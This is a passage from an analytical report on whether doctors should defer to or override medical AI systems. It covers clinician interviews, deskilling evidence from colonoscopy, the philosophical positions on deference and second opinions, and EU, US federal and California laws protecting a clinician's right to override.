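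Some of the doctors interviewed felt this pressure, but the interviews don't show how often doctors gave in to it. In one version of the tool, the AI had already talked to the patient and agreed on a treatment, and the doctor could either sign off on the plan or call the patient in. Every doctor who used this version called the patient in, which is some evidence that doctors resist the pressure. But this was a simulation, and signing off would be much more tempting in a clinic running two hours late.

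The doctors generally preferred a version that gave them figures, such as the risk of a complication, without recommending anything. They liked not having to remember the statistics, and some complained that a recommendation made an uncertain decision look clear-cut or ignored a patient's earlier traumatic birth. Lawton and colleagues therefore advise hospitals to buy tools that give information without recommendations, at least until product liability law changes. They also want hospitals to tell staff in writing that they aren't expected to defer to the tools.

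That advice rests largely on doctors' preferences and on who would be blamed. In the trauma experiment described earlier, a summary of the patient's information without a recommendation did not significantly improve decisions. Preserving doctors' sense of autonomy can conflict with improving their decisions, because the display that leaves them feeling most free may also correct the fewest of their mistakes.

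Doctors in the simulation also protected their authority by usually not telling the patient that they were using AI. One said they would certainly not pass on the computer's suggestion of a vaginal birth, because it went against their own clinical judgement. This avoids the loss of trust that participants in the lung scan survey showed when a radiologist wanted less testing than the AI. But the patient never learns that there was a disagreement, so they can't ask about it.

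### Feeling like the author of a diagnosis

Psychologists define the sense of agency as the feeling that one causes and owns one's actions. A radiologist has it if the report she signs feels like her own conclusion. It differs from autonomy, which depends on what she is actually free to do.

Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, knew of no validated way to measure the sense of agency in clinical decisions, so they wrote a questionnaire for AI-assisted diagnosis. Clinicians rate 22 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). The statements cover three things:

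- Influence: whether the clinician felt that the system steered or restricted her, for example by making her question her own judgement several times.
- Ownership: whether the decision felt like her own, for example because she would have reached essentially the same one without the system.
- Responsibility: whether she considers herself accountable, for example by being ready to defend the decision to an outside reviewer.

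The researchers are using the questionnaire to compare two kinds of advice. Medical students and clinicians in Milan diagnose five written cases with a single AI recommendation, and then five with two competing diagnoses, each with a persuasive argument. The researchers hope that having to judge between the arguments will keep people thinking. They have published the design but no results. Since everyone gets the single recommendation first, practice or tiredness could also explain any difference between the two halves.

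A questionnaire like this could be useful for studying override rules because a doctor's scores on its three parts can differ. Under a strict deference rule, a doctor might score low on ownership and high on responsibility because she would be blamed for a decision she didn't make. Lawton and colleagues call a clinician in this position a "liability sink", after the heat sink that draws heat away from a computer chip. All 21 doctors in their simulation expected to be liable if a patient came to harm. One described acting as a "vessel" who passed the AI's facts on to the patient.

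However, a high ownership score is not always a good sign. A radiologist with automation bias may feel that a diagnosis is her own, even though she would have written a different one if the AI had suggested it. And a radiologist whom the AI has just saved from missing a cancer should disagree that she would have reached the same decision alone, which lowers her score. A hospital that tried to maximise the score could therefore discourage its doctors from learning from the AI. The score would be more useful for choosing between two rules under which doctors are equally accurate.

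### Burnout

Losing control may harm doctors as well as their diagnoses. *Radiologist burnout* (Parikh and Lexa, 2026) lists a lack of control as one of six established causes of burnout among physicians. The review found two surveys, both from China, that measured burnout in relation to radiologists' use of AI, and their results conflict.

The first survey covered 6,726 radiologists. Burnout affected 40.9% of those who used AI and 38.6% of those who didn't, and it was more common among heavier users. The second survey covered radiologists and imaging technicians at 68 public hospitals, and found less burnout among radiologists who had used AI for longer. Both surveys collected data at a single point in time, so they can't show that AI caused these differences. AI may appear to increase burnout because overworked departments are quicker to buy it. Radiologists who dislike a tool may also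 stop using it, which would make long-term use appear to reduce burnout.

In the first survey, AI use was associated with a further increase in burnout among radiologists who had a high workload or a low acceptance of AI. Radiologists who don't accept AI can leave it switched off when its use is voluntary, but a compulsory rule would remove that option. As far as Parikh and Lexa describe it, the survey didn't ask about such rules, so this is only a reason to measure burnout before and after introducing one.

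Parikh and Lexa also write that some radiologists now explain in their reports why they reject an AI's false alarm, apparently because they fear being blamed. They argue that this slows radiologists down and makes them resent the low-value work, but they give no figures. A hospital may therefore end up with something like a justification requirement without adopting one.

### Whether doctors can still do without the AI

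The freedom to override an AI is only useful to doctors who can tell when it is wrong. They have to find disease that the AI misses and recognise when something it flags is harmless. Both skills take practice, and doctors who always work with AI may get less of it.

Seven of the 18 radiologists in Amsterdam and Zurich worried about automation bias or dependence on AI, mostly as a problem for the future. Two worried specifically about trainees. One compared them to people who learn to drive only in automatic cars, and said a radiologist develops a feel for what is normal by being the first to read hundreds of cases. Another radiologist expected instead to stay alert, out of a wish to catch the AI's mistakes.

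Parikh and Lexa point out that reading large numbers of normal scans helps radiologists remember what normal anatomy looks like. Radiologists lose some of this practice when AI clears the easy mammograms, and calculations of saved reading time leave out that loss. They would keep full control over the remaining cases but might gradually become worse at judging them.

The best-known evidence of actual skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible polyps on the video during the examination. From then on, the date of the appointment determined whether a colonoscopy used AI. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

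The researchers looked at how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. They mainly compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

| Period | AI used | Examinations | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | No | 648 | 22.4% |
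| After | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. If it reflects a real change in the doctors, they missed adenomas in about one in five of the patients in whom they would previously have found them.

But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first three months and 1,382 in the next three, an increase of 74%, so the doctors may have been more hurried or tired. No centre went without AI over the same months for comparison. Even the examinations with AI found adenomas less often than the unaided ones had before, though that difference could be due to chance. If it is real, it could reflect a general decline caused by heavier workloads or a different mix of patients, or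 a loss of skill that the AI only partly offset.

Doctors who have done thousands of colonoscopies are also unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like within three months, so a change of habit seems more likely than lost knowledge. A doctor who is used to waiting for the AI's marks may search the screen less actively on a day without them, much as readers of mammograms looked less at a cancer that the AI had missed. That habit might disappear after a few weeks without AI, whereas lost knowledge would take longer to rebuild. Testing the same doctors again after a break from AI would help show which explanation is right.

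The Polish study also measured only part of what a doctor needs to override AI. A doctor who finds fewer adenomas without AI will presumably notice fewer of those the AI misses, but the study did not test whether she has also become worse at dismissing the AI's false alarms. To test that, researchers would have to show doctors known AI misses and false alarms before and after months of routine AI use.

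None of these studies compares skill loss under compulsory and voluntary use. The Polish doctors were under neither arrangement, because the date determined whether they used the tool. Voluntary users might keep their skills better because they do some cases alone, but a doctor who likes the tool may use it every time even if no rule requires it.

Whether radiologists read a scan before or after the AI could affect their skills more than whether the AI is compulsory. The German lung screening ordinance requires software, but radiologists must read every scan alone first, so they still get practice. AI-first reading gives them no such practice. A hospital could test this by randomly assigning radiologists to AI-first reading, AI-second reading or voluntary use for a year, and having them all read the same set of scans without AI at the beginning and the end.

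## Whether doctors ought to defer to a more accurate system

Suppose a radiologist has kept all her skills and faces no paperwork or risk of a lawsuit. She disagrees about a scan with an AI that is, on average, more accurate than she is. Philosophers have discussed whether she ought to follow the AI, keep the right to reject its output, or ask another doctor.

### The argument for following the AI

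Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, published in 2021, argue as follows:

1. A doctor who knows of a source that is more knowledgeable, accurate and reliable than she is should treat it as an expert and bring her verdict into line with it.
2. AI systems will eventually be such sources in some areas of medicine.
3. So, other things being equal, doctors will have an obligation to follow them.

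One argument for deference extends ordinary medical practice. A general practitioner who is unsure about an MRI scan should adopt the specialist's opinion. If an AI beats the specialist in every way that the specialist beats the general practitioner, then the specialist should adopt the AI's opinion. Its proponents assume that AI will become this good, but warn against exaggerating what it could do when they wrote.

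The obligation can give way to practical know-how that nobody can encode in software, a patient's right to refuse AI-assisted care, or a patient's values. Bjerring and Busch treat the AI as a decision aid that doctors are not bound to follow, so they are not proposing a deference rule.

Most of Bjerring and Busch's paper is about the drawbacks of following the AI. In their example, a network trained on data from millions of patients estimates that a woman called Mary has a 92% risk of an aggressive breast cancer. It combines hundreds of variables in a way that no scientist can explain. Her doctor accepts the estimate, but when Mary asks why her risk is so high, he can only cite the network's track record. The network might also rank the removal of both breasts far above the treatment Mary prefers, and he couldn't tell her why. They conclude that the obligation to follow the AI conflicts with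 patient-centred medicine, in which doctor and patient share information and decide together, but they leave open which should take priority.

They consider the objection that doctors already prescribe drugs nobody fully understands. They reply that a doctor can at least tell the patient who took part in the drug's trials and how well it worked. But a hospital could give Mary similar information about the network, such as how many of the people given a 92% risk went on to develop the cancer. That wouldn't explain her own risk, but a drug trial doesn't explain why the drug should work for her either.

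A 2020 paper by Grote and Berens is more a warning about the problems with deference than a case for it, although Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, also count it as a defence of deference. Grote and Berens describe a clinician who is 80% confident that a patient has one skin disease, while an algorithm reports similar confidence in another. She can't ask the algorithm for its reasons, and the two confidence figures may not mean the same thing. Grote and Berens write that deferring "would seem like a reasonable choice", especially for a novice, since the algorithm has probably learned from several experts. But they add that its opacity prevents her from judging how far to trust it, and that fear of blame may tempt her to defer anyway.

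### What average accuracy can settle

If an AI is more accurate than a doctor on average, that is a reason to follow it when the two disagree, but a weaker one than it may seem. Take a yes-or-no diagnosis that the AI gets right 90% of the time and the doctor 85%, and suppose their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 22% of cases, and the AI will be right in about 61% of those. A doctor who knows nothing else about a disputed case should therefore still follow the AI.

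Often she does know something else. Suppose that in a quarter of the disagreements she has information the AI lacks, such as last year's scan, and that she is right in 80% of these. (All these figures are invented.) For every 100 disagreements, that gives:

| | Disagreements | AI right | Doctor right |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has information the AI lacks | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| She has no such information | 75 | 56 | 19 |
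| Total | 100 | 61 | 39 |

If a doctor always follows the AI, she gets 61 of 100 cases right. If she follows it except when she has extra information, she gets 76 right. A strict deference rule would therefore cause 15 avoidable mistakes, even though the AI diagnoses more accurately than she does.

This result depends on her recognising which 25 cases are the exceptions. If she believes she has special knowledge in all 100, she gets only 39 right and would do much better under the strict rule. The radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues could not reliably tell the AI's good predictions from its bad ones, so confidence is a poor guide. An earlier scan is a better guide because a colleague can also look at it.

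Bjerring and Busch touch on this problem in a footnote. In a study of eye scans, the gap between an AI and clinicians shrank considerably once the clinicians had the patient's history and notes. A reviewer of their paper suggested that junior doctors might therefore have a stronger obligation to defer than experienced ones, since they may have less information. Bjerring and Busch set the issue aside by assuming that future systems will have more information than even the experts. If so, the exceptions mostly disappear, and following the AI is the better policy. But that assumption did not hold for the chest X-ray system that lacked the clinical history, or for the software in Aberdeen that couldn't compare a mammogram with the previous one.

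### Whether responsibility requires control

Pozzi and colleagues call the second position the overruling approach and find it mainly in ethical and legal guidelines. The Montreal Declaration, for example, wants a human being to take the final decision on matters that affect a person's life, if time and circumstances permit. The idea of meaningful human control, which fits this approach, comes from debates about automated weapons. The argument behind it runs roughly like this:

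1. The doctor has to answer to the patient for the decision.
2. Nobody can properly answer for a decision that she had no power to refuse.
3. So the doctor must be able to reject the AI's output, particularly when she cannot check it.

This argument is convincing where answering for a decision means taking the blame. If a hospital makes a radiologist recall every woman the AI flags, it can't fairly blame the radiologist for a needless recall. But the hospital could avoid this unfairness by letting her decide or by accepting the blame itself. The Dutch cardiologist who spoke of a "straitjacket" thought a directive would relieve doctors of responsibility in this way. The argument therefore shows that whoever controls a decision should take the blame for it, but not that this should be the doctor.

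Patients can be compensated for harm even if nobody had control over it. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, discuss a comparison with medicines, whose side effects society tolerates partly because institutions have rules for compensating people. They don't think such rules are enough for diagnosis, because somebody must also be able to explain why one diagnosis was preferred to another.

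The argument supports keeping control with the doctor only if we add the premise that patients do better when the person who answers for a decision also makes it. Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard come close to stating that premise in a commentary described by UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). They argue that a clinician who will answer for the result, and expects to see the patient again, weighs the options differently from a system with nothing to lose. They also say that accountability is real only if the clinician still reasons about the decision. A radiologist who signs whatever the AI produces doesn't meet that condition, even if she has the formal power to refuse.

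Having to answer for a result can plausibly improve how clinicians weigh options, but it can also distort their decisions. For example, a radiologist who fears a lawsuit may call back a patient she believes is healthy. The purpose-based account of autonomy also implies that if the case for physician control rests on benefit to patients, it weakens as evidence grows that an AI serves them better.

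*Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* quotes the International Code of Medical Ethics, under which doctors must not alter sound judgements "on the basis of instructions contrary to medical considerations". A hospital could reply that an AI's proven accuracy is itself a medical consideration. The code would still protect a doctor whose hospital told her to follow the AI in order to save money.

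A doctor's right to reject AI outputs she can't check is easier to defend for some outputs than for others. A radiologist can look again at a mark on a head scan, but when a system calculates a 92% risk from hundreds of variables, the doctor's only check is the system's track record. If she rejected every figure of this kind, she would lose the AI's help with patterns that no doctor can see.

Pozzi and colleagues object that the guidelines don't say when overruling is appropriate, so a doctor who simply dislikes algorithms could reject a reliable system. Their example is the 2015 Smiler rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers in England, which seriously injured five people after staff overruled a computerised safety system. They acknowledge that similar incidents with medical AI are poorly documented.

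This is a good reason to give doctors guidance on when to override the AI, but a weaker reason to take away their power to do so. The guidelines that Pozzi and colleagues quote mostly require that a doctor can override the AI, and a doctor with that power can still follow the AI every time. The rollercoaster is an unusually easy case, because a ride should stay stopped until somebody finds out why the computer stopped it. Diagnosis often has no such safe default, since both a missed disease and a needless treatment can hurt the patient.

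### Sending disagreements to another doctor

Kempt and Nagel offer a compromise, which they call the rule of disagreement. If an autonomous diagnostic AI contradicts the diagnosis of the physician in charge, another physician must give a second opinion. If the AI agrees, nothing more needs to happen. Their argument has four steps:

1. When a competent colleague disagrees with her, the physician in charge must justify her diagnosis, and the two can settle the matter by exchanging reasons.
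2. An AI can neither give reasons of this kind nor respond to hers, and it cannot share responsibility.
3. So she can't responsibly adopt its diagnosis, which she is unable to confirm, or reject it, since she can't show where it went wrong.
4. Another physician can exchange reasons and share responsibility, so the disagreement should go to one.

They hold this view even when software explains the AI's output, because they think that the physician still has to interpret the explanation and that her own assumptions shape how she does so.

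Kempt and Nagel support the argument with an analogy. A physician asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. The colleague gives a different diagnosis but dies before they can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel say the physician may not simply adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer bear responsibility for it.

That seems right, but it doesn't follow that she needs a third doctor. She could take the colleague's record as a reason to look again, find what the colleague had probably noticed, and change her mind for reasons she can explain. A radiologist can do the same with an AI's mark. The case for a compulsory second opinion is stronger when the radiologist looks again and still can't say why she and the AI differ.

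Kempt and Nagel admit that their rule gives up some of the time AI might save, and they would drop it where no doctor is available. The rule also works only if the physician forms her own diagnosis first. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), a summary of the paper, they warn that physicians may wait for the AI's answer and fit their own diagnosis to it. To prevent this, they suggest software that only reacts to a physician's diagnosis, and an appeal to professional ethics. Neither measure would be enough, since readers in the Milan mammography experiment often gave up correct answers even after first reading the mammograms alone.

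### Mistakes that the doctor and the AI share

The rule of disagreement does nothing when the physician and the AI make the same mistake. In *Agree to disagree*, a reply to Kempt and Nagel, Jongsma and Sand argue that the burden of justifying a diagnosis should be the same whether or not the AI agrees. Pozzi and colleagues add that agreement can do harm by making a doctor more confident in a wrong diagnosis, which other researchers have called "false confirmation".

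How much this matters depends on how often the AI and the doctor misdiagnose the same patients. In the table below, the AI is again right 90% of the time and the doctor 85%. The middle column shows the results if their mistakes are unrelated, and the last column shows the results if some cases are hard for both, perhaps because the disease barely shows on the scan.

| Per 1,000 cases | Unrelated mistakes | Some cases hard for both |
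|---|---|---|
| Only the doctor is wrong | 135 | 90 |
| Only the AI is wrong | 85 | 40 |
| Both are wrong | 15 | 60 |
| Disagreements sent to another doctor | 220 | 130 |

The doctor makes 150 mistakes in either version. Under the rule, a colleague has no chance to catch 15 of them in the first version and 60 in the second. A hospital that counted only disagreements would also think the second version looked better, because it has fewer of them.

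Doctors and AI sometimes miss the same disease. In the London mammography study by Warren and colleagues, the first reader and the AI had both cleared about two-thirds of the women who later developed interval cancers. Some of those cancers were probably not visible at the time, so the doctor and the AI would have missed them under any rule. Researchers can also underestimate shared misses, because they learn of them only if the patient has another test or becomes ill.

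Pozzi and colleagues go too far, though, when they say that treating agreement and disagreement differently is unwarranted if nobody knows who is right. When a doctor and an AI give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. In the table, the doctor is wrong in more than 60% of disagreements, but in only 2% to 7% of cases where the two agree. If second opinions are scarce, it makes sense to use most of them on disagreements. A hospital could also send a small random sample of agreed cases to another doctor to estimate how many mistakes the two share.

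### The pulmonary embolism case

Pozzi and colleagues test all three positions on an imaginary patient. A 75-year-old with chronic kidney disease and a history of gastrointestinal bleeding comes to an emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A CT scan shows a small pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in an artery of the lung. An untreated embolism can kill, but the drugs that prevent further clotting can cause serious bleeding, and very small clots may not always need them. Clinical guidelines don't determine what to do in this case.

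A hypothetical AI system called PE-TER recommends a full dose of anticoagulants for a patient. The system performs about as well as clinicians and has been in use for over five years. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, would give no drug and monitor the patient closely. The patient seems stable and is afraid of anticoagulants after a bad experience with them.

Under the deference approach, Dr Parker would prescribe the full dose. Pozzi and colleagues object that she and the PE-TER software rely on different information. PE-TER compares the patient's data with the outcomes of many similar patients, while she can see the patient and listen to their worries. High accuracy in detecting clots also doesn't make a system an authority on how much bleeding risk this patient should accept.

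This is a good objection to automatic deference, but Bjerring and Busch could accept much of it, because they say that doctor and patient may look for another treatment if the AI's recommendation conflicts with the patient's central values. The example is also a little unfair. Pozzi and colleagues say that PE-TER compared the patient with people who were stable and generally healthy, despite the patient's history of bleeding and kidney disease. If so, it used the wrong comparison group, and Dr Parker can reject its advice for an ordinary medical reason.

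On the overruling approach, Dr Parker would keep to her plan. Pozzi and colleagues think this wastes PE-TER's recommendation, which might lead her to consider a short course of anticoagulants as a middle way between the two plans. But a doctor who is free to reject advice is also free to follow part of it, as many physicians did in the sepsis experiment. The case also doesn't show that the short course is better for this patient. It may carry some of one plan's bleeding risk and some of the other's clotting risk, so she needs a medical reason to choose it beyond its being a compromise.

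Asking a second physician takes time, and a patient with an embolism may not have much. The second physician might also recommend yet another treatment, such as a clot-dissolving drug, leaving three opinions instead of two. Delay is less of a concern here than in most emergencies because Dr Parker already plans to wait and watch, and she could telephone a colleague while monitoring the patient. A third recommendation might show that the decision was even less certain than she had thought.

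Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol can handle every disagreement, and that some disagreements don't need resolving. A doctor and an AI may differ over which evidence to use, how much weight to give it, or what matters most to the patient. Dr Parker's and PE-TER's recommendations may even both be cautious, one reducing the risk of bleeding and the other the risk of another clot. Dr Parker could repeat a test, look for more evidence, adjust a dose or refer the patient to a specialist, depending on the source of the disagreement. Pozzi and colleagues also think a disagreement over treatment gives her a new duty to be open with the patient.

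They complain that most of the literature uses examples that are too simple. Kempt, Nagel and Jan-Christoph Heilinger had raised a similar concern in a 2023 paper on "meaningful disagreements" with AI, but reached different conclusions.

Even when a disagreement is unresolved, someone has to decide whether the patient gets the drug tonight. Without a hospital protocol, the doctor on duty decides, with whatever time and confidence she has. That amounts to voluntary use of the system, which has its own problems. A hospital could instead ask her to record whether she disagrees about the finding, the risks or the patient's wishes, and require a second opinion for only some of these disagreements.

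### A disputed finding and a disputed treatment

The case for deference is strongest when the dispute is about a finding. In *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi and Jongsma describe a 68-year-old whose symptoms could come from a severe heart condition or a less urgent digestive problem. The patient either has the heart condition or doesn't, and further tests may show which, so it makes sense to ask whether the doctor or the AI is more often right. In the embolism case, however, Dr Parker and PE-TER agree that there is a clot, so a better scan would not settle their dispute.

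Parsons and Rodman make a similar distinction. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at diagnosing from written cases and health records, but say that choosing treatments, tests and follow-up has no single correct answer and means deciding which risks a particular patient should accept.

On this view, the decision to recall a woman after screening is partly a treatment choice, though it looks like a diagnosis. In the threshold model, a more accurate AI gives the radiologist a reason to change p, her estimate of the risk, but not the weights she puts on a miss and a false alarm.

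A flag combines an estimate of risk with a judgment about how much risk justifies a recall, because somebody has to choose the score above which the software raises it. In Aberdeen, a stricter setting would have removed a third of the software's disagreements with the human readers on the same images. If a hospital tells radiologists to defer to flags, it also requires them to accept the developer's or the programme's choice of how many false alarms to accept for each cancer found. The argument from accuracy supports deferring to a well-tested estimate of risk, but a radiologist could accept that estimate and still decide not to recall the woman.

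## Laws that protect the right to override

Philosophers still disagree about whether a doctor should defer to a more accurate AI system. Lawmakers in the European Union, the US Congress and California have mostly sided with the clinician, writing rules to stop an AI's output from replacing her judgement. The rules differ in whom they bind and in what happens to a hospital that punishes a clinician for disagreeing with the AI. At the end of November 2026, the main provisions were still either bills or laws not yet in effect.

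### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires companies that sell high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and "disregard, override or reverse" its output in any particular situation. Article 26 requires hospitals and other users to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

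These articles protect the ordinary clinician less than they seem to. The power to override belongs to whoever the hospital assigns to oversee the system, who could be the head of radiology rather than the radiologist reading the scan. Neither article bans punishing a clinician for disagreeing with the system, and Article 26 leaves the hospital free to organise its own staff and resources. National authorities enforce the Act. The 2024 text allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of these duties, though each country decides to what extent public bodies can be fined.

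The duties were due to apply to medical devices in August 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed this to 2 August 2028 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). According to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*, the new date applies to AI devices that need certification from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products against EU law.

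Some hospitals may use tools that Article 14 does not cover for years after that. A system already on the market by August 2028 falls under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. The test applies to each type and model, so later copies of an unchanged head CT tool may be exempt too. Systems meant for public authorities, perhaps including some public hospitals, have a separate deadline, set at August 2030 in the 2024 text.

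The European Commission could also narrow the AI Act's duties for medical devices. By 2 August 2027 it must specify where medical device law already gives equal or better protection, so that the matching requirements in the Act can be limited. It has not yet decided whether human oversight will be one of them.

### The Right to Override Act

The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (S. 2997, 2025) is much more detailed about the workplace. It would bind health insurers and almost anyone who employs or pays health care professionals, from a large hospital to a school with a nurse's office. The protected staff include home health aides, doctors who only have admitting privileges at a hospital, and insurers' employees who decide on coverage. The bill's definition of AI covers software that applies clinical guidelines, so it would probably include many rule-based alerts, such as the one for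 kidney disease.

A clinician could override an output "in a timely manner" if she judged at the time that this was appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law. Her employer would have to:

- adopt a policy that keeps AI output from replacing her independent judgement;
- tell staff that it uses AI and that they may override it;
- train them in when and how to override, and in the system's limitations and possible biases;
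- set up a committee that includes the staff's union, if there is one, and at least as many non-managers as managers;
- review the committee's suggestions and staff feedback on outputs that often need overriding.

The committee would meet at least every quarter, but the employer would not have to follow its advice.

The employer could not punish a clinician for an override that met these conditions. Under the bill, punishment includes dismissal, demotion, a more burdensome schedule, a bad performance review and the loss of a chance to train or travel. The Department of Health and Human Services would handle complaints about an employer's policy, and the Department of Labor would handle those about punishment, with penalties of up to $76,987 per violation and ten times as much for repeat violations. Clinicians could also sue in federal court, even if they had agreed to settle disputes by arbitration.

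For complaints to the Department of Labor, the bill uses the burden of proof from a law that protects whistleblowers in the airline industry. Under that law, a worker need only show that the protected act contributed to the punishment. The employer must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the worker in the same way anyway.

The bill also restricts "override data", meaning any record of whether clinicians followed an AI's output. The employer's policy would have to prohibit sharing such data about a named clinician, or about a group whose members others could reasonably identify. The employer could still review how well the AI performs.

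This restriction could rule out peer comparison and written reasons that colleagues can read, the two methods that worked in the antibiotic trials. A hospital that used either for AI overrides would apparently be sharing data about specific clinicians. Even an ordinary note in the patient's record ("AI mark is old calcification") documents an override and is visible to other staff. The bill has no clear exception for such notes, though the drafters presumably didn't mean to restrict them.

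The bill may make it harder to discipline careless clinicians. Suppose a radiologist dismisses nearly every AI mark without a second look and honestly believes she is right. The bill's test is her own judgement at the time, so she could argue that it protects all her overrides. Her hospital could still discipline her for reading scans badly, but it might have to prove that the overrides were not a decisive reason for doing so. The colleagues reviewing her work might also not be allowed to see her override record.

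Senator Edward Markey introduced the bill on 9 October 2025. MeriTalk reports that he told a Senate hearing about nurses who need permission from a supervisor three floors away to override software, and staff sanctioned for disagreeing with an algorithm. Russ Altman, a Stanford professor who testified at the same hearing, asked instead that every health care organisation have a process for vetting AI before using it. A right to override is a poor substitute for such vetting, because a clinician who sees one patient at a time can't easily tell how often the tool is wrong.

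LegiScan lists three Democratic sponsors for the *Right to Override Act* (2025) and, as of 30 August 2026, no action since the bill went to committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

### The California bill that the governor vetoed

Two California bills on clinical judgement reached Governor Gavin Newsom in September 2026. He vetoed the one that would have protected workers from retaliation, AB 2575 by Assembly Member Liz Ortega.

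*AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026), an April analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, gives the arguments for and against the bill. Ortega argued that employers press staff to defer to AI systems that may be opaque, wrong or biased, and that staff risk being blamed when the advice fails. Her bill therefore protected workers who followed the AI as well as those who overrode it. The California Nurses Association, one of the bill's two sponsors, added that state law set few standards for tools that increasingly shape clinical decisions.

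At that stage the bill also banned employers from using technology to "replace or limit" a worker's professional judgement. TechNet and two other groups objected that tumour-detection software had long replaced part of a radiologist's judgement, with great benefit. They had a point, since any useful tool changes what its user has to work out for herself. Ortega agreed to remove the ban.

A wider coalition of hospitals, insurers and the California Medical Association, which represents doctors, kept up its opposition. Its July letter, the California Hospital Association's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026), makes three main arguments:

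- Compliance has a fixed cost, which falls hardest on the clinics and hospitals that serve poor patients.
- New liability could make hospitals reluctant to use helpful tools, which would delay savings and better care.
- Hospitals could not use peer review or discipline to deal with a clinician whose override had harmed a patient.

Much of the cost argument was about a requirement to give staff detailed information about each tool, and lawmakers dropped that requirement before they passed the bill. The letter also cites an estimate that wider use of AI could save American health care $200 billion to $360 billion a year, but the estimate doesn't show how much of that saving would be lost if hospitals couldn't punish staff for disagreeing with the AI.

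The objection about discipline is more serious, but it applies better to the federal bill than to AB 2575. The final text of AB 2575, as given in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), barred retaliation "based solely on" a worker overriding or relying on an AI's output. Workers still had to meet the standard of care and follow their employer's written policies, so a hospital could have disciplined a radiologist for a careless reading whether or not she had overridden the AI.

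Under one exception in that text, workers had no duty to follow a policy that required them to accept the AI's output, defer to it or refrain from overriding it. A hospital could have written such a policy but could not have punished anyone for disobeying it. A rule that required workers to explain overrides in writing would probably have remained enforceable, because it would still have let them override.

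The bill would also have barred developers and hospitals from arguing in lawsuits that a clinician's failure to override a faulty output was a superseding cause, meaning a later event that breaks the legal link between their own mistake and the injury. They could still have argued that the clinician shared the fault.

The Assembly gave its final approval by 51 votes to 16 on 31 August, and Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives two reasons for his veto: the "solely based on" standard was impractical, and the state's labor commissioner lacks the medical expertise to judge clinical standards of care. He praised the bill's aims and urged lawmakers to try again.

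The weakness described in the first reason is real. A hospital that resents a radiologist's overrides can usually cite something else as well, such as slow reading times, so that the override is no longer the sole reason for disciplining her. The federal bill's looser test would cover that case, but it would also let a poor radiologist contest a deserved suspension by showing that her overrides contributed to it. A compromise would protect overrides for which the clinician gave a plausible clinical reason at the time, as judged by a panel of doctors. That would also answer the governor's second objection, though it would bring back the paperwork.

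### The California law that passed

Newsom signed the other bill, Assembly Member Mia Bonta's AB 1979, on the day of the veto. From 1 January 2027, it requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" whenever an AI's output informs a patient's care (GovBuddy, *AB 1979*, 2026).

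An earlier version of the bill would have required hospitals to ensure that clinicians actually exercised independent judgement. The California Hospital Association called that unenforceable because it made hospitals responsible for what clinicians did. The final wording is easier to comply with, since a hospital can show that its radiologists were free to disagree with the AI but can hardly prove that each of them exercised independent judgement. However, nobody breaches this duty if a radiologist accepts every AI mark without checking. The association took a neutral position after the changes, according to its *Bill Tracker*.

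AB 1979 doesn't specifically ban retaliation or restrict override data, and it gives clinicians no new right to sue. The state's medical boards have jurisdiction over doctors who violate it. Licensing boards can also ask a court to stop a violation that amounts to practising without a licence. Because the boards mainly license individuals, a hospital that pressures its radiologists to agree with the AI may face little direct risk.

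The law's second provision could have a larger effect on diagnosis. Hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices may not let AI "independently perform" any clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals. If reading a mammogram is such a function, a California screening clinic could not let software clear normal images without a radiologist, as the PRAIM researchers modelled, or let AI decide the cases where its confidence is high, as Agarwal and colleagues proposed. The ban protects the radiologist's role, but it also prevents a potentially large saving in reading time if the AI is accurate enough.

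Retinal screening is less clear, because the software already produces a diagnostic report at the point of care. The ban has no exception for devices that federal regulators have cleared, but a clinic could argue that the doctor who receives the report makes the diagnosis. World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*, a Chinese-language newspaper article drawing on the Mercury News, reports that neither Bonta's office nor the nurses' association gave an example of AI now in use that the law would stop.

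### Other states and medical boards

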